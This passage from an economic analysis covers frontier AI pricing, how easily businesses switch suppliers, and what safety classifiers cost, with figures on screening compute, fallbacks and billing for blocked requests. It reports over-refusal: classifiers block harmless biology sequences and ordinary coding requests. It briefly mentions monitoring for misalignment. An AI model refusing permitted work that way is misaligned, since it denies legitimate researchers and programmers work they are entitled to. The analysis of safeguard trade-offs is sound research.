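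Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and that most of them are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. In October that top 1% spent a median of $10,200 per employee on AI, compared with $16.32 at the median firm. A safeguard that irritated a few hundred software companies could therefore cost a lab more revenue than one that irritated every law firm and bakery in the country.

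### What businesses paid for Fable

Ramp has published the most detailed figures on how many businesses buy the most expensive models. Its general AI index counts card and invoice payments, as Kharazian explains in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. By the autumn, the index covered more than 85,000 American businesses, with startups overrepresented. A card payment to Anthropic doesn't show which model the company used, so for model-level figures Ramp relies on a narrower sample of businesses that use its product for managing token spending, which records their usage every day.

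Kharazian reported in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* (August 2026) that Fable 5 had made up 6% of the tokens these businesses bought from Anthropic over the previous month, and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost about half as much as Fable, made up 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI and 23% of their spending on its models. Fable brought in roughly three quarters as much money as Sol, so if its tokens cost twice as much, businesses bought a little over a third as many.

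Those shares also show how much each lab charged for its best model relative to its others. Fable cost about twice as much per token as the rest of Anthropic's models combined. Sol cost slightly less than the rest of OpenAI's, which is unusual for a flagship. Its users may have reused a lot of cached input, which is text the model has already processed and which labs bill at a steep discount. OpenAI's customers could choose its best model without paying extra per token, and far more of them did so than Anthropic's customers.

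Kharazian overstated the evidence in concluding that Fable had revealed "a new upper bound for how much businesses are willing to spend". Fable had been available for only about a month, after the US government briefly blocked its release, and its classifiers and retention rule may have put off customers who could easily afford it. Businesses may also sensibly save their most expensive model for the hardest 6% of their work. Ramp warns that the firms in its sample are more technical than usual, so that Fable's real share was probably even lower. But companies that install software to control their token bills probably pay more attention to prices than most, which would make the sample understate Fable's share.

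Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, gave a different figure for the same month. He listed Ramp's breakdown of July spending, with Fable 5 at 8.0%, Opus 4.8 at 28.0% and Sonnet 4.6 at 8.3%. These are most likely shares of spending on every lab's models. Willison described them as shares of spending on Anthropic's models, but the list's ten entries are all Claude models and add up to only 63%. That total is close to Anthropic's 60.5% share of spending on all labs' models among Ramp's businesses in one week of October, reported in SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). Dividing Fable's 8.0 by 63 gives 12.7% of Anthropic's total, not far from Ramp's 11.4%, so the 8.0% and 11.4% figures probably describe the same behaviour with different denominators.

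Willison's list also shows what customers bought instead of Fable. The Opus models account for 40.8 of the 63 percentage points, and the cheaper Sonnet and Haiku models for only 14.2. So Anthropic's customers did pay for quality, but they mostly bought the second-best model, Opus, rather than pay double for Fable.

### The drop in frontier use after August

Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that frontier models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in early August to 45% in early September, using a broad definition of "frontier" that includes Opus and Sol as well as Fable. Some businesses told Ramp they had set company-wide defaults to steer employees towards standard models such as Sonnet and GPT-5.6 Terra. Employees at these companies may never compare the two kinds of model, because someone in finance or IT has already chosen the default.

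Even after the drop, frontier models' 45% share of tokens was higher than at the start of July. They also accounted for most spending, with 67.7% in September and 69.5% in October, by Kharazian's figures. September's spending share and the 45% token share together imply that businesses paid about 2.6 times as much per frontier token as per standard token. This estimate is rough because the token share describes early September and the spending share covers the whole month, but it may be the best available measure of the everyday premium that businesses pay.

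Over the same period, AI got much cheaper overall. Ramp's effective price, which is what businesses actually spend per million tokens on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in early September. By late October it was 48% below its peak (Phillips, 2026, *The AI boom has a new complication*), and an index from the research company Silicon Data had fallen 54% since late May. Kharazian reported in November that the average price had dropped 21% in a month.

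Average prices can fall without the premium shrinking. They fall when labs cut prices, but also when customers move to cheaper models or long-running agents reuse more cached text. Silicon Data's head of research, Steve Hou, told Phillips that customers were routing work to open-weight models, but Ramp found little sign of that among its own customers. They can both be right about their own data. Ramp's price index covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, so work that a customer moves to DeepSeek drops out of the index without directly lowering it.

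Lower prices did hurt the labs. Kharazian told Phillips that in August and September businesses had used more tokens without spending more, for the first time in Ramp's data. Spending grew again in October, but only by 1.65%.

### The autumn price cuts

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. On November 9, Anthropic undercut it by 20% with Fable 5.2. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* that the difference was larger for cached input. Anthropic charged 20 cents per million cached tokens, while OpenAI charged $1. Later that month, OpenAI matched Fable's list price with GPT-6.2 Astra.

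Models had already been getting cheaper to use. SaaStr reports that Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, and cites an estimate that price cuts cost Anthropic about $600 million in the third quarter, or 3.5% of its revenue. In October, Anthropic released Haiku 5.5, its smallest current model, and cut the price by 90% to match OpenAI's Luna, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. Specialised models are adding to the pressure on prices. Kharazian (2026), in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*, reports that Jev, a model designed to use few tokens on particular business tasks, gained a percentage point of market adoption within a month.

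After these cuts, Fable still costs twice as much as Opus, but the difference has shrunk from $5 to $4 per million input tokens. If Haiku now costs 10 cents, the same as Luna, it must have cost about $1 before, so Fable has gone from about ten times the price of Anthropic's cheapest model to 80 times. Customers whose tasks Haiku can handle have less reason than before to pay for Fable, with or without safeguards, while those who need Fable are paying less than in the summer, which leaves a bit more room for other burdens.

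### How long the premium lasts

Here are the main price ratios and the share of use that went to the more expensive option:

| More expensive option | Alternative | Period | Price ratio | Share that chose the more expensive option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models | Open-weight models with equal scores | 2025 | 10 to 1 | More than 70% of OpenRouter's tokens |
| Closed models | Open-weight models, as used | May to September 2025 | 6 to 1 | About 80% of OpenRouter's tokens |
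| Frontier models | Standard models | September 2026 | About 2.6 to 1 | 45% of tokens in Ramp's sample |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic's other models | July 2026 | About 2 to 1 | 6% of Anthropic's tokens in Ramp's sample |

Customers were most likely to choose the cheaper option when the price difference was smallest, perhaps because they care mainly about how good the alternative is. In 2025 many of them didn't consider an open-weight model a substitute for Claude, whatever its scores, so they stayed with Claude despite a tenfold difference in price. Opus was an excellent substitute for Fable, so a twofold difference was enough for customers to choose it.

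The premium for any particular model therefore disappears as the alternatives improve. Nagle and Yue found that the average time an open-weight model took to match the best closed model's score on GPQA fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks in the first half of 2025. The lag doesn't seem to have fallen much since, although the later estimate uses a different benchmark. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka used Artificial Analysis scores to put the best open-weight model about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones on December 3, 2026.

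The gap was wider in cybersecurity, where the research group Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). So a lab with a strong model for security work can charge for its lead about twice as long, at least against open-weight competitors.

Rival labs catch up sooner. By Tunguz's count, the average frontier model holds the top position for 41 days. Kharazian told Phillips that business spending is "not particularly sticky" and that billions of dollars move between providers when a new model comes out.

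For programming and other technical work, a lab that keeps releasing better models can probably keep charging two to three times the price of a standard model. Few businesses have been willing to pay double that for the very best. For translation, role-play and probably most customer support, the premium is close to zero. A lab can't spend the whole premium on safeguards, because a more capable model usually costs more to run.

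Because the lead is short, delaying a release for safety is expensive. Anthropic held back its first Mythos-class model for two months in the spring of 2026. If a model's advantage over open-weight competitors lasts three months, a delay that long uses up most of the time when customers have the strongest reason to pay extra for it.

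## How hard is it for a business to change its AI supplier?

A lab can keep customers who would prefer another model if switching is too much trouble. Economists call this trouble a switching cost. Changing AI models can take a minute of a programmer's time or most of a year's work by engineers and lawyers, depending mainly on what the customer has built around its current model and whose data passes through it.

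### What a switch involves

The technical change is small. A program that calls Claude sends its requests to an Anthropic address, with an Anthropic key and the name of a Claude model, and a programmer can replace all three in minutes. Rival APIs format some things differently, such as a model's request to use a tool, so a direct move may take a few days of coding. OpenRouter removes most of that work by using one format for every model. Developers can also name a backup model in advance and set the conditions under which the software switches to it.

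Then the company has to check whether the new model can do the same work. Developers adjust prompts by trial and error to suit one model, and an instruction that produces a table with Claude may produce three paragraphs with GPT. A careful company keeps a few hundred past requests with known good answers, runs the new model on them, and rewrites the prompts until the results are as good as before.

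Agents, which take many steps without supervision, are harder to move to a new supplier because small errors add up. In an invented example, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish a 30-step task without a mistake about 74% of the time. A rival with 97% accuracy per step would do so only about 40% of the time, although the two models look almost equally good on single questions.

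A supplier that will handle confidential data also has to pass a review by the company's security and legal staff. They check where the supplier stores the data, for how long, and who pays if it leaks. The company may also have to tell its own customers. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that processes personal data for a customer needs the customer's authorisation before passing the data to another processor. If the authorisation is general, the company must still announce the change beforehand so that the customer can object. Contracts often set the notice period at about 30 days.

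Some companies have also promised to spend a fixed amount with a lab or cloud provider over a year or more, in return for a discount. If they leave early, they may pay for tokens they never use.

| Step | Rough time | When a company can skip it |
|---|---|---|
| Change the API call | Minutes to a few days | Routing software already handles it |
| Rewrite and retest prompts | Days to weeks | A person checks every answer anyway |
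| Adapt and retest agents | Weeks to months | It has no agents working unsupervised |
| Security and legal review | Weeks to months | It has already approved the supplier |
| Notify its own customers | Often about 30 days | Their data never reaches the model, or they already know about the supplier |
| Run down contracts and spending commitments | Up to several years | It pays by use, or the same cloud sells the new model |

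These times are rough estimates, and a company can work on several steps at once. The steps in the last three rows mostly concern the supplier, so a company doesn't repeat them for every new model. It can usually skip them if it moves from Fable to Opus, or if it already pays both Anthropic and OpenAI and moves work from one to the other.

Whether switching is worthwhile depends on how much a company spends on AI. Suppose that testing a rival's model costs $60,000 in staff time and the rival is 10% cheaper. A company that spends $20,000 a month would save $2,000 a month and need 30 months to recover the cost, by which time both models will be obsolete. A company that spends $500,000 a month would recover it in about five weeks. Even if its switch cost five times as much, it would break even in six months.

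### How many models businesses use

Demirer and colleagues examined which models Microsoft Azure's business customers used. The share of firms using a single model in a given month fell from more than 75% in mid-2023 to just over 50% in mid-2025. Most firms that used several models in June 2025 sent more than 90% of their tokens to one of them, although a substantial share sent at least 15% to a second. Demirer and colleagues think most firms were trying out other models rather than dividing their tasks between them.

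This is weak evidence of loyalty to a lab. OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure at the time, so a firm with two models probably had two from OpenAI. A firm that also bought Claude through Amazon could still count as a single-model customer.

Executives at large companies report much more variety. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) surveyed 100 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million and found that 81% were testing or running models from at least three families, up from 68% in the previous survey. Wang, Kahl and Xu work for Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI. The executives also weren't chosen at random. "Testing" could mean that two engineers tried a model for a week, so a company could be in the 81% and still send nine tenths of its work to one model, as most of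 the Azure firms with several models did.

Developers' apps also use models from several labs. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most popular model in two popular coding apps on OpenRouter, Cline and Roo Code, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a strong second in both. But an app has many users, and each may stick to one model.

Fradkin was puzzled that Claude held its position. It cost $3 per million input tokens, compared with $1.25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark on which Gemini scored 72.9%. Programmers can't have stayed with Claude because of the API call, which was trivial to change. Fradkin suggests that they may have noticed qualities that the benchmark didn't measure, liked the brand, or used coding tools that worked better with Claude. A lab can keep the last two advantages longer than a benchmark lead, which would give it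 some protection when it adds a safeguard.

### What happens when a new model comes out

Model launches are another test of how readily customers switch. Demirer and colleagues report that most of Claude 4 Sonnet's users came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, just as most of 3.7's had come from 3.5 in February 2025. But demand for 3.7 remained substantial even though Claude 4 Sonnet cost nearly the same. The researchers take this as evidence that the models differ in ways that public benchmarks don't capture, though some of the customers who stayed with 3.7 may not have tested the new model yet.

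Businesses on Azure also switched models quickly. After OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of firms using the two models that had been most popular fell immediately and steeply. Established companies can evidently adopt a new model quickly when the supplier stays the same.

By contrast, both studies conclude that two cheap models from other labs added demand. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released in February 2025, was soon used more than any of the cheap or fast models Fradkin compared it with, yet none of them lost users at the same time. In August 2025 xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which was free on Roo Code. It won a huge share of use on OpenRouter within a week, while use of Claude 4 Sonnet continued on its earlier trend. A programmer who wouldn't pay Claude's price for a routine job may use a free model for it.

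Both studies compare use shortly before and after a launch (about 20 days on either side in Demirer and colleagues' study). That is long enough to detect a switch by a developer who only has to change one line of code, but far too short for a company that needs a legal review. Some of the apparent new demand may also have come from customers who had been buying elsewhere and joined OpenRouter for the new model. The launches are therefore good evidence that moving between one lab's models is easy, but weaker evidence that customers don't move between labs.

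### Anthropic's rise in Ramp's data

Over a longer period, the labs' positions changed dramatically. Ramp's monthly index tracks the share of American businesses on its platform that pay each lab:

| Month | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 7.9% | about 32% |
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| June 2026 | 42.4% | 39.5% |
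| August 2026 | 43.8% | 39.8% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |

The figures for April 2025 come from VentureBeat (2026), those for October 2025 from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*, and the rest from Ramp's later updates. In 12 months, Anthropic's share went from about a quarter of OpenAI's to slightly above it. Kharazian wrote that no software industry had ever been this dynamic and called the cost of switching between the two labs' coding tools "minimal".

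Part of the spring jump in both labs' figures probably comes from changes in Ramp's sample or in how Ramp counts. Ramp's June update implies that Anthropic had 41.0% and OpenAI 39.6% in May, so each lab would have gained about seven percentage points in one month. The sample was also growing, from over 50,000 businesses in Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) to more than 70,000 by the summer, according to *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026).

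The index also covers the biggest companies poorly. Ramp's report counts any firm with 100 or more employees as large. When Anthropic took the lead, a spokesperson told Axios that OpenAI's large projects "are not engagements where customers pay with a credit card" (*Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*). Ramp does count invoices, but it misses corporations that use other expense systems.

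Even so, Wang and colleagues' survey supports the general picture. In January 2026, 78% of the large companies surveyed used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's, a ratio of 1.8 to 1. Ramp's ratio for the same month was also 1.8 to 1, although most of its customers are much smaller.

### Switching, new buyers and second suppliers

A lab can gain business customers without drawing them away from a rival. In *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026), Ramp concluded that Anthropic was doing this in January 2026. About 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, and both labs lost about 4% of their customers a month. Ramp argued that OpenAI's rate would be higher if businesses were leaving it for Anthropic.

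Ramp also reported that 16% of businesses paid both labs, up from 8% a year earlier. But in the same article, Anthropic's share a year earlier was only 4%. If the 8% has the same denominator, it must be wrong, because at most 4% of businesses could have paid both labs. The overlap would then have grown at least fourfold.

By spring, some businesses do seem to have replaced OpenAI. According to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026), 52% of businesses that used either lab used both. If that figure describes April, it is possible to work out how many paid only one. The two labs' shares add up to 66.7%, a sum that counts every business with both suppliers twice. So about 43.9% of businesses must have paid at least one lab, and 22.8% both:

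| Share of all businesses | January 2026 | April 2026 | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid only OpenAI | 19.9% | 9.5% | −10.4 |
| Paid both | 16.0% | 22.8% | +6.8 |
| Paid only Anthropic | 3.5% | 11.6% | +8.1 |
| Paid at least one | 39.4% | 43.9% | +4.5 |

Anthropic gained 14.9 points over these three months. About 6.8 points, nearly half, reflect more businesses paying both labs. Another 4.5 match the growth in businesses paying at least one of the labs. The remaining 3.6, about a quarter of the gain, equal OpenAI's net loss and are the best estimate of businesses replacing OpenAI with Anthropic. These are net figures, so more businesses could have switched if OpenAI was also winning new customers.

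Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* reports that Anthropic won about 70% of first-time purchases at the time when a business chose between the two labs. A business that has never bought AI has no supplier to leave, so a lab's reputation and terms can affect its choice immediately.

Ramp's May article also says that 43% of Anthropic's customers had "switched" from another AI vendor, but it doesn't define the word. Only about a third of Anthropic's customers could have dropped OpenAI, because about two thirds still paid OpenAI in April, by the calculation above. Many of the 43% had probably added Anthropic while keeping an older supplier, or had left a supplier smaller than OpenAI.

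The number of businesses with two suppliers kept growing. In October 2026, 56.8% of businesses paid for AI, according to Kharazian's figures. The shares that paid Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of businesses must have paid both. That is half of those that bought AI, and they have already done most of the paperwork for moving work from one lab to the other.

Cancellations don't capture such moves, because a company can shift 80% of its tokens from Claude to GPT and still count as a customer of both. In October, Anthropic's share of businesses rose by 1.1 percentage points while OpenAI's stayed flat, yet token spending grew by 2.1% at OpenAI and only 0.5% at Anthropic. An unpopular safeguard may therefore weaken a lab's revenue well before it reduces its customer count.

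Many business customers cancel entirely. At a steady 4% a month, a lab would lose about 39% of them in a year. Consumers leave faster. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) estimates from card payments that the major AI providers keep only 20% to 45% of their paying consumers from one year to the next, and that switching rises around major model releases. The 4% figure is an average across businesses of every size, and a two-person startup with a $20 subscription is much more likely to cancel than a bank that has spent six months connecting Claude to its records.

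### How large companies buy

At a large company, employees usually choose from a list of models that a security or IT team has approved. They can switch quickly between models on the list, but any other model has to be reviewed first. If the team removes a model because of a new contract term, thousands of employees can lose access on the same day, even if they like it. The company-wide defaults that businesses described to Ramp are less disruptive, because a company can steer employees to a cheaper model without changing its supplier.

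Buying through a cloud provider spares a new customer much of the purchasing work. Amazon, for example, offers Anthropic's own platform to companies through their existing AWS logins, billing and access controls, as VentureBeat reported. But Amazon also sells OpenAI's models, and Microsoft's Azure has added Claude, so a company can often switch labs without switching cloud providers. A spending commitment to Amazon therefore ties the customer to Amazon but does little to keep it with Anthropic. Companies have also become more willing to deal with labs directly. About 80% of those in Wang and colleagues' survey were comfortable doing so, up from about 40% in March 2024.

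Many companies buy finished software instead of calling a model themselves. In the same survey, 65% said they preferred products from established suppliers when available, because of trust, easier purchasing and integration with their existing systems. Google includes Gemini in its Workspace office software, and Microsoft sells Copilot alongside its own. Ramp considers this a form of indirect lock-in that Anthropic and OpenAI lack. The maker of an application often chooses which model it uses, so one decision by a software firm can move thousands of businesses from one lab to another.

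Wang and colleagues write that switching costs are rising. Their evidence is that many of OpenAI's customers still use older models that they adopted early and that "work well enough". This shows inertia, but a company that keeps an old OpenAI model might still be willing to switch suppliers. An investor in OpenAI also benefits if people believe that early customers stay.

However, they also found that large companies have been moving away from fine-tuning (training a model further on their own data) and towards writing better prompts and routing tasks to different models. This makes switching easier, because a company can take its prompts and test cases to another lab but not a fine-tuned closed model. Routing software makes it easier still. It sits between the company's programs and its suppliers and sends each request to a model according to rules on price, speed or type of task, so an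 engineer can redirect work by editing one rule.

A heavy user can prepare to switch suppliers without leaving its current one, as Uber has done. According to VentureBeat, the share of Uber's engineers using AI coding tools rose from 32% to 84% within months, and the company spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months, largely on Claude Code and the coding tool Cursor. It responded by testing OpenAI's Codex as a hedge. If Codex passes the tests, Uber can move work to it whenever Anthropic's prices or terms become unattractive.

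### Who can leave in a day

A developer who pays by card and uses a marketplace can switch suppliers within minutes. A programmer whose employer allows both Claude Code and Codex can switch just as quickly, because the programmer reads the output and will notice if the new tool is worse. A company with two approved suppliers, routing software and a good set of tests can redirect much of its simpler work within a day.

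A bank that sends client records to a model probably needs months to change suppliers, unless it has already approved another one. The same is true of a hospital, or a software firm whose contracts require it to tell clients about a new data processor. Companies with complex agents in production are also slow to switch, even when the legal side is simple, because they can't trust the replacement until they have watched it handle unusual cases.

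The slow customers bring in less of the labs' revenue than one might expect. Most of it comes from a small group of mainly venture-backed companies, many of which have the engineers to test a rival's model and spend enough to make the effort worthwhile. Some probably have large contracts that hold them for a while, but they can still send new projects elsewhere. If a company's AI use doubles in a year and all the growth goes to a rival, the original lab's share of its work falls to half, even if no existing program changes supplier.

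Switching costs also do little to help a lab that attaches a safeguard to a new model, as Anthropic did with Fable. A bank that objects to the terms can keep using the older model it has already tested, and the lab loses the sale of the upgrade.

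## What do safeguards cost the lab and its customers?

Most published figures on the cost of safeguards come from the labs, and Anthropic's are the most detailed. The figures for computing are fairly precise because a lab can measure it on its own machines. The figures for customers' lost work and their lawyers' hours are rough percentages at best.

### The cost of screening

A classifier runs alongside the model it guards, so it uses computing power on every request, even though nearly all requests are harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the system Anthropic built to stop people from extracting information about weapons. One classifier checks the customer's prompt. Another estimates, at each token the model writes, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. Both are language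 models that Anthropic trained on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects (the "constitution").

The prototype was far too strict to sell, since it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The improved version, which used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted subjects, added 23.7% to the computing cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That increase represents only about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and it applies to a classifier for chemical weapons alone. With rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-alarm rate was about 1.74%.

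Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made the screening much cheaper by checking in two stages. The average cost of screening is then

$$\text{cost per exchange} = c_1 + p \cdot c_2$$

where c₁ is the cost of a cheap check that runs on everything, c₂ is the cost of a thorough check, and p is the share of exchanges that the cheap check passes on. In an early design, the cheap check was a small classifier that cost about a third as much as the thorough one and passed on about 10% of traffic. Screening therefore cost 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as checking everything thoroughly, and the cheap check accounted for 77% of that.

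The researchers then replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula that uses numbers the guarded model has already computed while writing its answer. By their estimate, a probe on a mid-sized open-weight model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe itself adds almost no computation and passed on about 5.5% of traffic, so the total computation fell from 0.43 to about 0.055, which matches the eightfold reduction they report.

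| Anthropic's system | Computing cost, relative to the older system | Share of production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older system: separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that checks prompt and answer together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a thorough one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a thorough classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final system's extra computing at roughly 1%. The two papers support the claim that extra computing fell from about a quarter of inference (running the model) to about 1%, since the new system uses 3.5% of the computing that the earlier classifier did, and 3.5% of the earlier 23.7% is 0.8%. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the 1% is for guarding Opus 4.0, a larger model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the same classifier adds a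 smaller percentage to a model that takes more computing to run. But the direct comparison in the table still shows a reduction of about 29 times.

In a like-for-like comparison, refusals fell by only about a third, from the 0.073% of queries that Cunningham and colleagues measured for an older-style system to 0.05% for the final one. Anthropic reports an 87% drop because it starts from an earlier figure of 0.38%. The final system also refused slightly more queries than the two designs before it, in exchange for using much less computing power.

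Screening can also slow answers down. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) found that a model the size of a small guard model needs about 27 milliseconds per verdict on an Nvidia B300 chip, or 107 milliseconds for four checks during a long answer. A person would hardly notice, but an agent making a thousand calls in a row, with four checks each, would lose nearly two minutes. The authors are designing a chip for this kind of work, so they have an interest in making today's screening look slow.

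Google also uses probes and two-stage screening to catch attempts to misuse Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces two-stage screening to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, in which a step that needed little computing discarded most cases, so only ambiguous ones needed more. According to Manohararajah and Thangarasa, Google's probe passes about 8% of traffic to a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the combination works better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. These figures are hard to reconcile, because running Flash on 8% of traffic should cost about a twelfth as much as running it on all traffic, unless the exchanges it receives are unusually short.

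OpenAI screens for biological misuse with a fast classifier that picks out relevant conversations and a reasoning model that decides whether the customer may see the answer. With GPT-6 Astra, it added monitoring for misalignment, or signs that the model is pursuing something its users and developers don't want. This monitoring covers all use outside OpenAI in which Astra operates tools. OpenAI acknowledges that the computing cost is significant but gives no percentage.

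Each check now takes less computing, but labs are running more of them. Anthropic's 1% figure covers only weapons classifiers, while Fable's classifiers also cover hacking and other subjects. In its launch posts for Fable 5 and 5.1, Anthropic didn't report how much computing these classifiers use.

### Blocked work

At launch, Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). Anthropic sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and told the user each time. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable also gave worse answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI. By the autumn, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* listed a narrow set of AI development tasks among the requests that visibly fall back to Opus.

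Comparing Fable's launch figure of under 5% of sessions with the weapons classifiers' refusal rate of 0.05% of requests exaggerates the difference, because a session can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests and flags were spread evenly, flagging one request in 400 would affect 5% of sessions. Fable would then interrupt requests at most about five times as often as the weapons classifiers. Real flags probably cluster in a few sessions, which would make the rate per request higher. Fable's classifiers also check the files, search results and stored memories that the model reads, so a document the user didn't write can trigger a fallback.

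The safeguards burdened biologists unusually heavily. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because making the classifier precise would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August, a retrained classifier cut biology fallbacks to Opus 5 by about 85%. People who wanted help with lab results, symptoms or coursework benefited most. Fable still sent virology, toxicology and molecular design queries to Opus 5, and Anthropic said that it wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

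Safeguards can block many legitimate users even when the false-positive rate is low. Anthropic counts a false positive only when the classifier blocks something outside the subjects it is meant to block. A vaccine researcher's question about growing a virus is inside those subjects, so blocking it counts as a correct decision, even though the researcher is legitimate and loses the use of the model.

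*BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening genetic designs for danger, provides an outside measurement of how Claude models handle biological sequences:

| Model | Harmless sequences refused | Toxin sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6% | 76.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37.6% | 82.8% |

Sonnet refused almost six times as many harmless sequences as Opus, while the difference in toxin refusals was within the margin of error. This suggests that some false alarms add little or no protection. Haiku refused no harmless sequences, but it refused no toxins either. At launch, Fable's blocked biology questions went to Opus 4.8, which probably also refused some of the biologists who had lost access to Fable.

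Security workers have had similar trouble. Anthropic's help page tells them to expect "high fallback rates", even though Fable can assist with routine security tasks. In July 2026, after the US government objected to a weakness in the safeguards, the company added a stricter classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The problem thus spread from security specialists to programmers in general, who account for most of the demand for frontier models.

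For the next version, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* told users of its coding tool to expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of the drop came from letting Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in software, which Fable 5 wasn't allowed to do. Some of it may only reverse July's increase, because Anthropic compared the new safeguards with the previous ones on Fable 5. Fable 5.1 still hands off requests to do penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses), write exploits, or search compiled programs for vulnerabilities.

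Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards, so comparing their benchmark scores gives some idea of how much performance customers lose. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Opus 5 scored 52.3%. The safeguards therefore reduced Fable's lead over Opus 5 from 8.6 points to 3.5. That is a large part of the advantage customers pay double for, although the test may contain more security-related tasks than ordinary programming does. The version 5.2 models scored much closer together on a test of scientific work, at 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, but because this is a different benchmark, the smaller gap doesn't show that the safeguards now reduce performance less.

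With Fable 5.2, Anthropic kept sending flagged security questions to Opus 4.8 and biology questions to Opus 5 in most applications. Opus 4.8 was the next-best model when Fable launched, but Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 have since overtaken it. Each time a better Opus comes out, the model that answers a security team's flagged questions falls further behind the frontier.

Anthropic has acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports that Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the safeguards. Perla's business benefits when customers use several labs, but his account is some of the only evidence that blocked requests, separately from price or data terms, have made people consider leaving.

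The safeguards also require staff. In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards by moving people from other teams, though it hasn't given a headcount. Paying outsiders to test safeguards is cheap by comparison. The public testing programme for the 2025 classifiers paid out $95,000 for thousands of hours of attempted attacks.

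### Who pays for a blocked request

Customers sometimes pay for requests that safeguards block. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* gives the rules as of September 2026. If a classifier blocks a request before the answer starts, Anthropic charges for it when the subject is biology, the development of competing AI models, or an attempt to extract the model's private reasoning, but not when the subject is cybersecurity. Anthropic says the charge makes large-scale attacks on its safeguards harder and applies to the subjects with few false alarms. If the block comes partway through an answer, the customer pays for the input and for everything the model has written so far, whatever the subject. The customer also pays for the fallback model's answer.

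Take a single request with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. The amounts below assume that the September rules also apply to Fable 5.2, that the fallback model costs half as much, and that it answers from the beginning without reusing stored text:

| What happens | Charge for Fable | Charge for the fallback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No block | $1.00 | None | $1.00 |
| Cybersecurity block before the answer starts | None | $0.50 | $0.50 |
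| Biology block before the answer starts | $0.40 | $0.50 | $0.90 |
| Block halfway through the answer | $0.70 | $0.50 | $1.20 |

A biologist would pay nearly the full Fable price for an answer from Opus, and a customer whose answer stops halfway would pay more than if Fable had finished it. In the cybersecurity case, the lab also loses money because it earns nothing for the screening and sells the answer at half price.

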